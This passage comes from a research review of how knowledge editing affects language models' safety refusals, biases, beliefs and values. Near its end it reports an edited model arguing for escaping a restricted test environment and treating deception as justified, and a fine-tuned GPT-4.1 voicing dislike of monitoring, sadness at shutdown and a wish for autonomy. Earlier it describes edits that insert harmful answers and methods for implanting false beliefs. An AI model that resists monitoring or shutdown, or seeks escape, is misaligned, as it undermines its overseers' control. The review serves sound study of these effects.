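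They also conclude that larger models withstand editing better, but their ROME results don't really support this. After ten edits, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model scored 25% on MMLU, about what guessing would give, while the 12-billion-parameter version scored 3%.

### Harmless edits and unsafe answers

In *SAME*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide a closer test of whether neutral edits make a model less safe. They edited Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 4B Instruct with false but harmless statements from CounterFact. They then asked the models malicious questions and used a classifier to judge whether each reply was unsafe. The table gives the percentage of unsafe replies. SAME is also the name of their own method, which is meant to preserve safety.

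| Harmless edits | Llama: AlphaEdit | Llama: MEMIT | Llama: SAME | Qwen: AlphaEdit | Qwen: MEMIT | Qwen: SAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.3 | 12.3 | 12.3 | 9.7 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| 500 | 12.3 | 12.4 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 9.9 | 9.1 |
| 1,000 | 14.0 | 12.4 | 12.0 | 9.6 | 8.7 | 9.0 |
| 1,500 | 16.7 | 12.7 | 12.3 | 9.9 | 8.3 | 9.0 |
| 2,000 | 21.0 | 13.3 | 12.6 | 14.0 | 9.6 | 9.1 |
| 2,500 | 17.9 | 14.9 | 12.6 | 12.6 | 9.9 | 7.9 |
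| 3,000 | – | – | – | 15.6 | 9.7 | 6.7 |
| 3,500 | – | – | – | collapsed | 10.7 | 5.8 |

The first 500 harmless edits with AlphaEdit did not change Llama's rate of unsafe answers, but the next 1,500 raised it from 12.3% to 21.0%. This is the clearest sign that many neutral edits can together make a model less safe. The rate rose much less with MEMIT, and differences of one or two percentage points may be due to chance.

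AlphaEdit did worse than MEMIT, which is odd. AlphaEdit's projection protects encyclopedia facts, so it was unlikely to do much to preserve refusals. But Gupta and colleagues found that MEMIT enlarges the edited matrices far more than AlphaEdit does. If larger matrices were the cause of unsafe answers, MEMIT should have done more harm. The two experiments used different settings, so this doesn't refute the mechanism, but it suggests that the general loss of abilities and the loss of refusals have partly different causes.

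After 2,500 edits, Llama's rate with AlphaEdit dropped back to 17.9%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model's general capability had declined, presumably making it less able to give a harmful answer. They saw something similar in a separate test that included harmful edits, where a badly damaged Qwen model drifted toward vague replies that the classifier counted as safe. The explanation is plausible, but they report general-ability scores only for 1,000 edits, which don't show how capable Llama was after 2,500.

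The rate of unsafe answers also doesn't track general damage, which is a further problem for the view that editing wears down values along with other abilities. After 1,000 harmless edits with AlphaEdit, Qwen scored only 47% on MMLU, compared with 64% after the same number of MEMIT edits. Yet its rate of unsafe answers was 9.6%, almost the same as before editing. Either the model kept refusing harmful requests while losing knowledge, or the damage hid a loss of safety by making its harmful answers less competent.

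#### How SAME constrains an edit

SAME starts by finding a "safety direction". Wang and colleagues ran harmful questions through the model twice, once with an instruction that pressed it to respond and once with an instruction to refuse anything harmful. They recorded the internal state at the last edited layer each time, and fitted a linear map T that turns the first kind of state into the second. For any state h, the safety direction is the step from h toward its safe counterpart, scaled to length one:

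$$d(h) = \frac{T(h)-h}{\|T(h)-h\|}, \qquad T(h) = Ah + b$$

The method uses this direction twice. When it searches for a change Δh that makes the model give the new answer o\*, it also rewards changes that point toward safety:

$$\Delta h = \arg\max_{\Delta h}\; \log P(o^* \mid s, r) + \alpha\,\langle \Delta h,\, d(h)\rangle$$

The coefficient α is small (0.05 for Llama), so the new fact still dominates. Then, when the method changes the model's weights, it adds a component along the safety direction at the last edited layer. AlphaEdit's projection already protects 20,000 Wikipedia samples from the edit, and the method adds harmful questions that the original model answered safely to that set.

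On harmless edits, SAME kept Llama's rate of unsafe answers between 12.0% and 12.6%. This didn't make the edits noticeably worse. After 2,500 of them, Llama gave the new answer to 93.3% of paraphrased prompts, compared with 87.3% with AlphaEdit. In Qwen, however, the rate of unsafe answers fell from 9.7% before editing to 5.8%. A method that only preserved safety would have kept the rate near 9.7%, so SAME may be pushing Qwen toward refusal with each edit. Wang and colleagues did not measure whether Qwen also began to refuse harmless requests.

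SAME probably protects refusals more than moral judgments. Both runs used the same harmful question and differed only in the instruction to respond or refuse, so the resulting direction should mostly capture the decision to refuse. Zhao and colleagues found that this decision is separate from the model's representation of harm. The same approach could protect moral judgments if someone built the direction from pairs of states that differ in the judgment.

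#### Harmful edits are a different matter

The content of the edits had a much larger effect than their number. When 5% of 1,000 edits inserted a compliant answer to a harmful question, AlphaEdit raised Llama's unsafe answers to 45.0%, more than twice the peak from harmless edits alone. Those edits directly targeted the behavior that the test measures, so they provide little evidence about the effect of editing neutral facts. *Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind* (Hazra, Layek and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and frequently cited paper, warned that edited models become less safe, but its edits also inserted harmful answers. It is evidence that editing can be misused, but provides little evidence about whether correcting a fact such as a country's capital wears down a model's values.

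### Edited biographies

Edits might also wear down behavior other than refusals. In 2024, Halevy and colleagues built Seesaw-CF, a dataset of 3,516 edits to people's gender, field of work, citizenship, birthplace or native language, to test whether editing makes models more biased. The first of its three kinds of test checks whether an edit to one person affects the same property for other people. For example, making someone a Japanese citizen should not make the model less confident about the citizenship of actual Japanese people. The second checks the edited person's other properties, such as field of work after a change of gender. In the third, the model writes freely about the edited person.

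The largest losses of confidence came from MEND edits to citizenship in GPT-J. The model's confidence in true facts about citizenship fell by 0.22 for East Asian people, 0.10 for Black people and 0.03 for white people. By region of origin, it fell by 0.28 for East Asia, 0.20 for Africa and 0.02 for North America. Halevy and colleagues suggest that the training data gave the model more robust knowledge of North Americans. If so, edits that disturb the weights for every fact equally could still do more harm to the model's knowledge of some groups than of others.

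The results for MEMIT are much less clear. When Halevy and colleagues grouped the results by race, GPT-J's confidence in citizenship rose for both Black and East Asian people. When they grouped them by region, two of their tables gave opposite signs for the same results. In the Llama 2 and Mistral models, most changes were below 0.01. The finding that editing particularly harms knowledge of Asian and African people therefore depends heavily on one method and one old model.

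Edits also damaged the model's recall of other facts about the same person. After MEMIT was used to edit people's gender in GPT-J, the model's accuracy on their field of work fell from 24% to 7%. This fits the finding by Takahashi and colleagues that damage centers on the edited subject.

Three annotators compared 252 pairs of free-writing texts from GPT-J before and after MEMIT edits, scoring each flaw from −1 (more present before) to 1 (more present after). Sexism rose by an average of 0.51 after edits to gender, but by only 0.03 after edits to field of work and less than 0.01 after edits to citizenship. Xenophobia rose by 0.17 after citizenship edits and did not rise after the others. In one case, the edited model described the physicist Arthur Schawlow as "a female cat".

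If noise were responsible, sexism should have risen whatever the edit was about, so the pattern points to the content of the edits. But the rise may not reflect a change in sentiment. Most of the gender edits turned a man into a woman, and the annotators' definition of sexism covers negative statements about women and too much emphasis on their family life. A text about a man has little room for sexism in that sense. GPT-J may already have written about women this way, and the edit may only have made it treat the subject as a woman. Comparing the edited texts with the unedited model's descriptions of real women would help to settle this.

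### How close these measures come to values

One objection is that none of this measures values. Refusals and confidence in facts about people are poor proxies for values, and TruthfulQA is mostly about misconceptions. All the results above could be correct even if editing left a model's view of lying intact.

Defenders of the wear view can reply that these are the closest things to values that anyone has measured at scale. Seesaw-CF has more than 700,000 fill-in-the-blank prompts, and Wang and colleagues tracked safety over thousands of edits, while Pope and colleagues made only ten. Also, if the damage doesn't depend on content, there is no obvious reason for it to affect knowledge, truthfulness and refusals but not moral judgments.

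This reply works only if editing degrades different behaviors at similar rates, and the evidence is mixed. Li and colleagues found that editing harmed knowledge, mathematics and reasoning about equally. But Qwen lost general knowledge with no visible change in safety, and Llama 2 became less truthful under MEMIT while keeping its general knowledge. Moral judgments could be more robust than refusals, perhaps because they appear throughout the training data, or they could be more fragile. So a drop in refusals after heavy editing is a reason to test a model's moral judgments, but it doesn't reliably show that they have changed too.

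The view that editing wears down values is most convincing for long series of edits made with methods that don't control the growth of the weights. A single edit, such as changing Australia's capital, should cause too little wear to affect any moral answer, except in the rare case where one edit disables the model. If a model's values shift after an ordinary single edit, the cause is therefore probably the content of the edit.

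## The case that values shift because they depend on beliefs

When people learn that a food is poisonous, they stop thinking it is fine to serve to guests. Their principle about harming others hasn't changed, but they now reach a different judgment about the food. If a language model's values depend on its beliefs in the same way, an edit that really changes a belief should also change some of the model's moral answers. If none of them change, that can be a sign that the edit failed.

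Most of the evidence for this view concerns facts. Researchers have measured in some detail whether an edit carries over to other facts that depend on it, but the claim that it then carries over to values is mostly an inference.

### How far an edit carries to other facts

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark called RippleEdits to test this. One of their examples gives the musician Prince a sibling he never had, Nicholas Carminowe. Six kinds of test then check the model's other answers:

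| Test | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Carminowe's siblings include Prince, since the relation runs both ways |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | The siblings of "Prince Roger Nelson" include Carminowe |
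| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before |

Cohen and colleagues wrote logical rules by hand for 54 relations and used them to generate roughly 19 to 27 questions per edit. They counted only edits that had worked on the edited question, and only test questions that relied on facts the model already knew. A low score therefore means a successful edit did not carry over properly.

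Edits did carry over to other names for the subject, with at least 86.8% accuracy in every setting. They mostly failed where the model had to combine the new fact with something else. For GPT-2 XL, the average scores in percent were:

| Test | ROME | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 26.5 | 29.0 | 39.1 |
| Compositionality I | 37.9 | 35.3 | 17.0 |
| Compositionality II | 37.7 | 39.1 | 13.6 |
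| Relation specificity | 37.6 | 39.1 | 34.4 |

The relation specificity scores mean that edits also disturbed most of the other facts about the subject that the model had previously gotten right, as the key-overlap formula predicts for ROME.

Cohen and colleagues also classified 200 errors from each of several edited models. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama edited with ROME, only 20.5% of the errors were the old answer. In 45%, the model declined to answer, for example by calling the matter "a mystery", and in the rest it gave another wrong answer or unrelated text. So when an edit failed to carry over to related questions, the model usually did not give its old answer.

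Putting the new fact in the prompt worked best. Cohen and colleagues wrote "Imagine that" and the new fact before each question. On average, this beat ROME by more than 10 percentage points in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX and by 29 points in Llama. They note that the method relies on attention instead of weight changes, which may explain why it helps. The model can attend to the new fact from any later word, and the weights that store related facts stay the same. By contrast, a ROME edit to Prince affects how the model processes "the founder of Paisley Park Records" only if the model has already identified the founder as Prince before the edited layer.

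The prompt method's advantage depends on how well the model can reason, though. In *RippleCOT*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested edits to popular subjects from the same benchmark. The prompt method beat ROME in Vicuna 7B, 82.0% to 68.7%, but did worse than ROME in the older GPT-J, 26.1% to 48.4%. Adding five worked examples that broke questions into steps raised the prompt method's scores to 89.8% in Vicuna and 47.5% in GPT-J. A model can therefore have the new fact in its prompt and still fail to work out what follows from it.

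### From a poisonous additive to a moral verdict

RippleEdits contains no moral questions, but the same logic extends to them. In the food-additive example, the model has to get from the edited fact to a verdict on serving the dressing:

1. Xanthan gum is poisonous (the edited fact).
2. The dressing contains xanthan gum, so the dressing is poisonous.
3. Poison harms people who eat it, so the dressing would harm the guests.
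4. It is wrong to harm guests, so it is wrong to serve them the dressing.

Step 2 resembles a Compositionality II question, because it starts from another subject (the dressing) and leads to the edited one. Step 3 resembles Compositionality I, because it combines the edited fact with a fact about poison already stored in the model. Only step 4 needs a moral principle, and the edit is no reason to change that principle. The model's verdict on the dressing changes because a factual premise behind it has changed.

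ROME passed about 38% of each kind of compositionality test in GPT-2 XL. If steps 2 and 3 each succeeded at that rate independently, the model would complete both only about one time in seven. The real figure is probably higher, because failures tend to occur together and larger models did better on RippleEdits. But an unchanged verdict could easily result from a failure at step 2 or 3, in which case it isn't evidence about the model's values. A tester can check for this by asking, "Is there anything poisonous in this dressing?" and "What would happen to a guest who ate it?" If the model answers both correctly and still approves of serving the dressing, its moral reasoning is at fault.

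Other tests in the benchmark also have moral counterparts. Xanthan gum's European food additive code is E415, so an edited model should also object to serving guests a sauce containing E415 (subject aliasing). It should still judge a label honest if it calls xanthan gum a product of fermentation (relation specificity). However, the benchmark has no counterpart to the question about lying to a friend. Cohen and colleagues note that they did not check distant facts, such as whether editing the capital of France changes a model's answer about the population of Poland. RippleEdits is therefore a useful template for testing warranted shifts, but not for finding unwarranted ones in unrelated judgments.

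### How deeply each method installs a belief

A model may use a new fact in one or two steps of reasoning without treating it like the rest of its knowledge. Slocum and colleagues measure this difference, which they call "belief depth", in three ways. They test whether the model uses the fact in tasks that never mention it (generality), whether the fact holds up under challenges and the model's own scrutiny (robustness), and whether the model's activations represent the fact the way they represent true statements.

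The researchers tested generality with practical tasks (such as the code for a smart oven), causal implications (the bakery safety rules) and rough estimates (the maintenance budget). Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers. The 24 facts ranged from events after the edited model's training data ended, which that data gave no reason to doubt, to claims that contradict basic science.

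AlphaEdit may have done poorly partly because it takes only single-sentence edits, so Slocum and colleagues had to break up the long description of each fact. The edited model often learned one part of the description without connecting it to the others, and making more edits for each claim did not consistently help. They found that very short sentences left out the context needed to link the claims, while longer ones blurred the representation that the method edits.

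Synthetic document fine-tuning used far more text. For each fact, the model was trained on 40,000 generated documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. The false belief typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Using more distinct prompts to generate the 40,000 documents hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions, but the model applied the fact much more widely in other tasks. An efficacy score alone would have missed this improvement. The wider use is what matters for values, because moral questions are seldom directly about the edited fact.

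Even with this method, the trained belief sometimes appeared in one setting but not in another. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to find errors in a text.

Prompting came close to document training on the generality tests, but it seems to produce something more like supposition than belief. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* tested this in the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3. In one test with 80 false facts, the ordinary model went along with the fact in 30% of its answers, but only 8% of its answers did so without mentioning that the fact came from the prompt. The researchers also used a tool that translates a model's internal state into the words it points toward. Words such as "false" and "incorrect" came up much more often when the ordinary model had a false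 fact in its prompt than when it had none.

They then trained the model on documents about many different facts, each with its own fact in the prompt. On simple questions about facts it had not seen in training, the share of answers that used the fact without citing the prompt rose from 9% to 65% after training on 100 facts, and to 86% after 10,000. The signs of internal disbelief also largely disappeared.

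An ordinary model whose prompt states that xanthan gum is poisonous might therefore reply that, according to the information provided, serving the dressing would be wrong. That reply is justified, and it is good evidence that the model can infer the moral conclusion from the stated fact. It is weaker evidence of what the model would do if it itself believed that xanthan gum was poisonous.

### Old answers that return and evidence that doesn't fit

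Edits to the weights can also leave the old fact in place elsewhere in the model. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call this "superficial editing". In one example, they edited Llama 3 8B to name Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden as president of the United States. The edited model completed "The President of the United States is" with Trump's name. But when they put the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" before the same words, it completed them with Biden's name.

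Xie and colleagues tried three kinds of text before the prompt: a question, a repetition of the old answer, and a Wikipedia summary about the old answer. With the Wikipedia summary, the old answer came back in 72.5% of cases after AlphaEdit, 55.0% after ROME and 52.7% after MEMIT, although all three methods had perfect efficacy. With a question, the figures were between 34% and 39%. They built the test set from cases that had already shown the problem, so the rates don't measure how common it is among edits in general. But the results do show that the old fact can still be available after an edit with a perfect efficacy score.

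Xie and colleagues found that the added text partly prevents the new answer from building up at the subject's name in the earlier layers, and that certain attention components in later layers then bring the old answer back. ROME changes only what one layer returns for the subject, so it does not change those components. Moral questions often come with this kind of context. A question that mentions how many bottled dressings contain xanthan gum, or that regulators consider it safe, might bring back both the old belief and the old verdict.

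Facts about people's opinions are a closer test for values, because models usually support such claims with evidence. *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* (Cao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) introduced FOE, a benchmark of 2,178 recorded opinions of 261 American public figures. Each edit reverses one opinion. For example, one edit makes the model answer that Kamala Harris supports an absolute right to own guns. These are facts about other people's values, so the benchmark doesn't measure the model's own.

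Cao and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 2. An answer got 0 if it did not clearly give the new opinion, 1 if it gave the opinion with missing, unsourced or contradictory evidence, and 2 if the evidence fitted. The results for ROME were:

| Question | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question (0–2) | 0.99 | 1.30 |
| Challenge to the new opinion (0–2) | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Direct question with a request for evidence (0–2) | 1.91 | 1.90 |
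| Multiple choice | 94.5% | 86.0% |
| Multiple choice after analyzing the evidence | 33.0% | 46.4% |

In the example about guns, the edited Llama gave only the new opinion. The edited Mistral also gave it, but called it "a bit misleading" and described Harris's work on a bill to ban assault weapons. On multiple-choice questions, Llama chose the new opinion 94.5% of the time when it had to answer immediately, but 33.0% of the time when it had to go through the evidence first. Reasoning apparently led the model to use facts that the edit had not changed. Moral questions that require reasoning could have the same effect.

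When the prompt asked for evidence, however, both models made up sources that agreed with the new opinion, such as a newspaper article in which Donald Trump supposedly defended abortion as a matter of personal freedom. Cao and colleagues conclude that the edited models can produce matching evidence but usually don't. The low scores on direct questions therefore partly reflect how the models answered, not only how shallow the edit was.

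The edits also damaged what the models had learned about the person. Before editing, Llama scored 1.73 out of 2 on other opinions of the same public figures, and after ROME it scored 0.08. For other people's opinions on the same issue, the score fell from 1.74 to 0.75. Learning that a politician had reversed a position on taxes would justify revising some guesses about their other positions, but not losing nearly all of them. An edit can therefore disrupt much of what the model had learned about a person without making the supporting evidence consistent with the edit.

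### When stable values mean a failed edit

These results suggest that values may look stable after a ROME edit because the edit never gave the model the belief that would have changed them. This explanation applies only where the new belief would warrant a change in values. The capital-city edit gives the model no reason to change its view of lying, so a stable view there is consistent both with edits being precise and with values depending on beliefs.

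Suppose a model still approves of serving the dressing after a ROME edit to the food-additive fact. Comparing this with its answer when the same fact is in its prompt can help show why. If it objects when prompted, it can reason from the fact to the verdict, so the edit is the likely cause of the failure. If it approves in both cases, the problem is more likely to be in its reasoning or its moral principles.

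The explanation also implies that deeper beliefs should change moral answers more. Slocum and colleagues did not test this, and they list implanting normative beliefs as an open question. In a somewhat similar experiment, described in *Consciousness Cluster*, Chua and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 to say that it is conscious, which it normally denies. According to a summary in *When AI Says It Feels* (2026), the model then expressed preferences absent from its training text. It said it disliked having its reasoning monitored, was sad about being shut down, and wanted lasting memory and more autonomy. The effects were smaller in two open-weight models, Qwen3 30B and DeepSeek V3.1.

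This comes closest to a change of belief that alters stated values. But the training changed what the model says about itself, which is very different from changing a fact about a food additive or a capital city. The new preferences might follow from the belief, since a conscious being has reasons to care about being shut down, or the model might be imitating the conscious machines in fiction, which tend to have such preferences. Either way, the change extended well beyond the trained statements, so an efficacy score would not have detected it.

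Other evidence is less favorable. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* also describes early trials that used its method to give models facts about their own situation in a few scenarios that tempt them to misbehave. The method did not clearly work better than putting the same text in an ordinary prompt. The paper suggests that small models already act as if they believed what they read in an ordinary prompt. If so, a deeper belief may change their behavior little, even if it makes them stop citing the prompt.

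Synthetic document fine-tuning seems a natural way to test the food-additive case, but researchers would have to keep moral reactions out of the documents. Thousands of documents that treat xanthan gum as poisonous would probably include news stories about angry diners and lawsuits against restaurants. A model trained on them could learn directly that serving xanthan gum is wrong, without inferring it from the belief that the additive is poisonous.

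### Who decides what else should change

All of this assumes that someone knows which answers ought to change. Philosophers use the term belief revision for the problem of how a rational person should adjust their other beliefs when they learn something new. Hase and colleagues argue that model editing inherits this problem, which philosophers have not solved. In one of their examples, a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, Canadian, or from the same third country, so it isn't clear what the model should now answer about Obama's nationality.

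They got around the difficulty by creating a world in which the right answers are known. They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences from real and invented facts, with fixed dependencies between the facts. For instance, where people studied affects what job they are likely to have. They trained a small language model of 83 million parameters on these sentences, and fitted a statistical model to the same data to calculate what a rational agent would believe after each edit. Then they edited the language model with a small amount of fine-tuning.

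Some edits should have changed a second answer, such as the person's job after an edit to their school. After these edits, the language model gave the new school 100% of the time but the correct new job only 1% of the time. Before the edits, it had matched the rational agent on 97% of these dependent facts. Its answers about other people hardly changed. These edits were excellent by the usual measures of efficacy and locality, despite the failure on dependent facts. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better, since theirs lacked some basic logical skills.

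Nobody has a comparable standard for moral answers. Asking people which verdicts should change may not provide one, since Hase and colleagues warn that even factual consequences are hard to label. Experts told that a newly discovered animal is a vertebrate could reasonably disagree about how likely it is to be venomous, and averaging their answers would hide the disagreement. With moral verdicts, people can also disagree about principles.

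One could instead ask the unedited model what it would conclude if the new fact were true, and check whether the edited model agrees. This tests whether the model is consistent with its own standards, without anyone supplying the right answer. But a model with bad standards could pass. The test also assumes that the model has one set of beliefs, and Hase and colleagues take seriously the possibility that language models instead simulate many different speakers. An edit might then change the beliefs of one simulated speaker but not another, depending on the prompt.

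Even the food-additive edit does not clearly determine whether the model's verdict should change. A model edited to believe that xanthan gum is poisonous still has the information that millions of people eat it without falling ill. It could reasonably conclude that the gum is poisonous only in large amounts and continue to approve of the dressing. The edit would clearly warrant a different verdict only if it specified that an ordinary serving causes serious harm. But that claim already supplies most of the argument against serving the gum, so edits that determine the right verdict more clearly leave the model less to infer.

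## Whether existing tests can detect a change in values

A stable score after an edit is evidence of stable values only if a change in values would have changed the score. Most editing researchers rely on locality scores, which are meant to detect damage to neighboring facts. A few have also compared edited and unedited models on questions about values, but their results depend heavily on whether the model answers in one word or in its own sentences.

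### What a locality score leaves out

In the CounterFact dataset from Meng and colleagues, one edit changes the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. A matching locality prompt is "The native language of Montesquieu is", and the model passes if it still assigns "French" a higher probability than "English". This prompt is nearly the same as the edited one, with a different French speaker, so it is a sensible test for spillover between facts, but it is very different from a question about lying. The score also uses only the probabilities of "French" and "English".

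Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, found side effects that such a test can miss. They used the editing method ROME to make a small version of GPT-2 place the Louvre in Rome. If a prompt mentioned the Louvre first, the edited model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". Words related to Rome, such as "Vatican", also became more likely.

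They then built a harder test, CounterFact+, which states the edited fact before each locality prompt: "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The table shows how often GPT-J preferred the original answer:

| Model | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83% | 63% |
| Fine-tuned on the new fact | 79% | 54% |
| Edited with MEMIT | 82% | 40% |
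| Edited with ROME | 79% | 33% |

The unedited model also drops by 20 points, perhaps because language models tend to repeat words they have just read. The edits therefore account for a drop of roughly 22 points with MEMIT and 26 with ROME. MEMIT scored better than fine-tuning on the original test but worse on the harder one. The same method would work for values. Putting a sentence about Sydney being the capital just before the question "Is it wrong to lie to a friend?" is a stricter test than asking the question alone.

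Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also compared the models' predictions for every possible next word, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_{w} P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{P^*(w)}$$

Here P(w) is the unedited model's probability for the word w, and P\*(w) is the edited model's. The divergence is zero if the two models make identical predictions. When the prompt included the edited fact, the divergence was about five times as large for ROME and eleven times as large for MEMIT as when it did not.

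Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* that standard locality scores can stay almost flat even when an edit changes a great deal. They used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits at once in Llama 3 8B Instruct, and varied the weight that MEMIT puts on preserving old associations from 150 to 1.5 million. The CounterFact locality score stayed between 87% and 90%. But the model's top prediction stayed the same on 95% of locality prompts with the strongest protection and only 74% with the weakest. On a second dataset, ZsRE, this share ranged from 83% down to 29%, while the standard accuracy score was slightly higher after editing than before.

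*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) has since adopted these more sensitive measures. They would be useful for values too, but they cover only the first word of the answer, so they miss a model that begins the same way and then argues for something different. They also don't distinguish a change in wording from a change in verdict. If the model now starts with "Certainly" instead of "Yes", the divergence rises even though the verdict is the same.

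### Scores that supply part of the answer

Many editing tests use a shortcut called teacher forcing. The tester feeds the model the correct answer piece by piece and checks whether it would have predicted each next piece. If the question is who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, the model is given "Wilhelm Conrad" before it has to predict "Röntgen", so it can get the surname right even if it could not answer the question unaided.

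Scores obtained this way depend little on what the model knows. Liu and colleagues sampled 2,000 ZsRE locality questions and found that the unedited Llama 3 8B Instruct agreed with the dataset's answer on only about a third of them, so for most of the questions it had no correct answer for an edit to damage. Its teacher-forced score was 40.6% on the questions where it agreed with the dataset and 37.6% on the rest.

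Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much such shortcuts inflate efficacy scores. They used six methods to edit Llama 2 7B to correct questions it had answered wrongly, then let it answer freely. On average, it answered 38.5% of the questions correctly, whereas the usual scoring gives about 96%. Apart from teacher forcing, the biggest problem was cutting off the model's answer at the length of the correct one. In one comparison with ROME edits in Llama 3 8B, 95% of answers were right when cut off this way, but only 48% were right when the model continued until it stopped on its own. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it, changed the subject or contradicted it. One answered that April Fools' Day ends at noon on "April 1st", then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd".

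Realistic scoring lowered the locality score much less after a single edit. With ROME in Llama 3 8B, the score on unrelated questions was 98% under the usual method and 92% when the model answered freely. So the claim that one edit leaves most unrelated facts unchanged holds up fairly well. After 1,000 sequential edits, locality with ROME and MEMIT was close to zero under both kinds of scoring.

Cutting off the answer could matter more for moral questions. A model might answer "Yes, it is wrong to lie to a friend" and then add that lying is fine when it benefits the liar. A test that scores only the first word would count that answer as unchanged. CounterMoral had a related problem, since its standard locality score was identical for every editing method.

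### Comparing answers in the model's own words

Pope and colleagues tried to avoid these problems by comparing whole answers. They used ROME to make ten sequential edits to Llama 3 8B, using questions from ZsRE. One edit changed the theater director Abel Seyler's place of death to Tirana, and another linked a man named Gar Forman to Brown University. None of the ten facts is a reason to change a moral view, so any resulting shift in values would be unwarranted.

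Their main test used a dataset of 135 traits, such as agreeableness, narcissism and belief in utilitarianism, with 1,000 statements for each. For each trait, the procedure had four steps:

1. The edited and unedited models each answered prompts that began "Is the following statement something you would say?", writing up to 112 tokens.
2. GPT-5 read 20 answers from each model and proposed a hypothesis about how the two differed.
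3. Another model, Qwen3 Next 80B, received the hypothesis and one new answer at a time. Without knowing which model had written the answer, it rated from 0 to 100 how well it matched the unedited model. It made 200 such ratings per hypothesis.
4. The researchers tested whether the unedited model's answers received higher ratings than the edited model's.

The last step produces an AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen answer from the unedited model gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen answer from the edited one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

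With 135 hypotheses, some would pass an ordinary significance test by chance. Pope and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last rank i at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × i/135. It accepts the hypothesis at that rank and all those before it. On average, at most about 5% of the accepted hypotheses should be false discoveries.

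They ran the same procedure on sentence openings from BOLD, a dataset for studying bias, and on questions from TruthfulQA. For comparison, they also tested two other changes to a model. One was "unlearning", in which developers had trained Llama 2 7B to forget Harry Potter. The other was training Llama 3.1 8B on reasoning written by the model DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the number of validated hypotheses, averaged over three runs, with their mean AUC in brackets:

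| Change to the model | Traits (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten ROME edits | 41.0 (0.63) | 37.3 (0.71) | 12.7 (0.71) |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 | 10.0 (0.59) | 0.7 (0.58) |
| Training on reasoning | 108 (0.74) | 25.3 (0.70) | 12.7 (0.71) |

An AUC of 0.63 indicates a modest difference. Given one answer from each model, the rater would order them correctly 63% of the time. The average covers only the hypotheses that passed, so the typical difference across all 135 traits is presumably smaller.

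The usual version of the trait test compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the model's next word, without having the model write an answer. On that measure, the ten edits changed the model's agreement with the statements by an average of only about 0.015. The traits with larger changes in agreement were not the ones where the free-form answers differed most.

There is good evidence that the procedure doesn't find differences between every pair of models. It validated no trait hypotheses after unlearning, even though Pope and colleagues doubled the number of ratings for that comparison. They also instructed a Gemini model to answer as one of 36 personas, such as a believer in Hinduism. In every run, at least one validated hypothesis described the persona correctly. However, the personas had a mean AUC of 0.94, which made them much easier to detect than the effects of the edits.

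### How much of the difference concerns values

GPT-5 summarized the validated hypotheses from the first run in several themes. One was that the edited model more often endorsed maximizing utility and dominance, and was more willing to justify harm or deception. If this is right, ten trivial edits made the model's moral views worse.

But Pope and colleagues tested only the separate hypotheses behind the theme, not the theme itself. Some of these hypotheses concern ethics, though they barely passed. One was that the edited model more readily treated deception and broken promises as means to good ends (AUC 0.58). Another was that it more often argued for escaping from a restricted test environment. This also had an AUC of 0.58, but it was no better than guessing when the rater applied it to answers about other traits (0.49). By comparison, the hypothesis that the edited model wrote about neuroticism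 in a clinical voice, with diagnoses and named scales, had an AUC of 0.73.

Each hypothesis also tends to combine several differences, and any one of them can make it pass. The hypothesis about deception, for example, also mentioned religious and psychological language. The most widespread change was that the edited model turned prompts into quizzes and rating scales. The summary cites 32 trait hypotheses for this change and only seven for harm and deception, three of which are also among the 32. A rater could recognize the edited model by its quizzes and so validate a hypothesis whose moral part was wrong.

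The drift toward Albania and the Soviet Union is another likely source of the moral theme. In one of the clearest differences (an AUC of 0.88), the unedited model described actors as entertainers, while the edited model described them as exiles, prisoners or victims of assassination. Text about dictators and dissidents contains more domination and deceit than text about film careers. The edited model also repeated itself, contradicted itself and changed the subject more often. Even the ordinary locality score averaged only 0.80 after the edits, which was already a sign of damage outside the edited facts.

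The model was also a poor choice for studying values. Llama 3 8B is a base model, which continues text and was not trained to answer as an assistant. If someone asks whether it would say something, it may continue with a quiz or a sermon, because text on web pages often continues that way. Even before the edits, its output drifted into Bible passages and personal anecdotes. Instruction-tuned models usually answer in a more consistent voice, so a change in their views would be easier to recognize.

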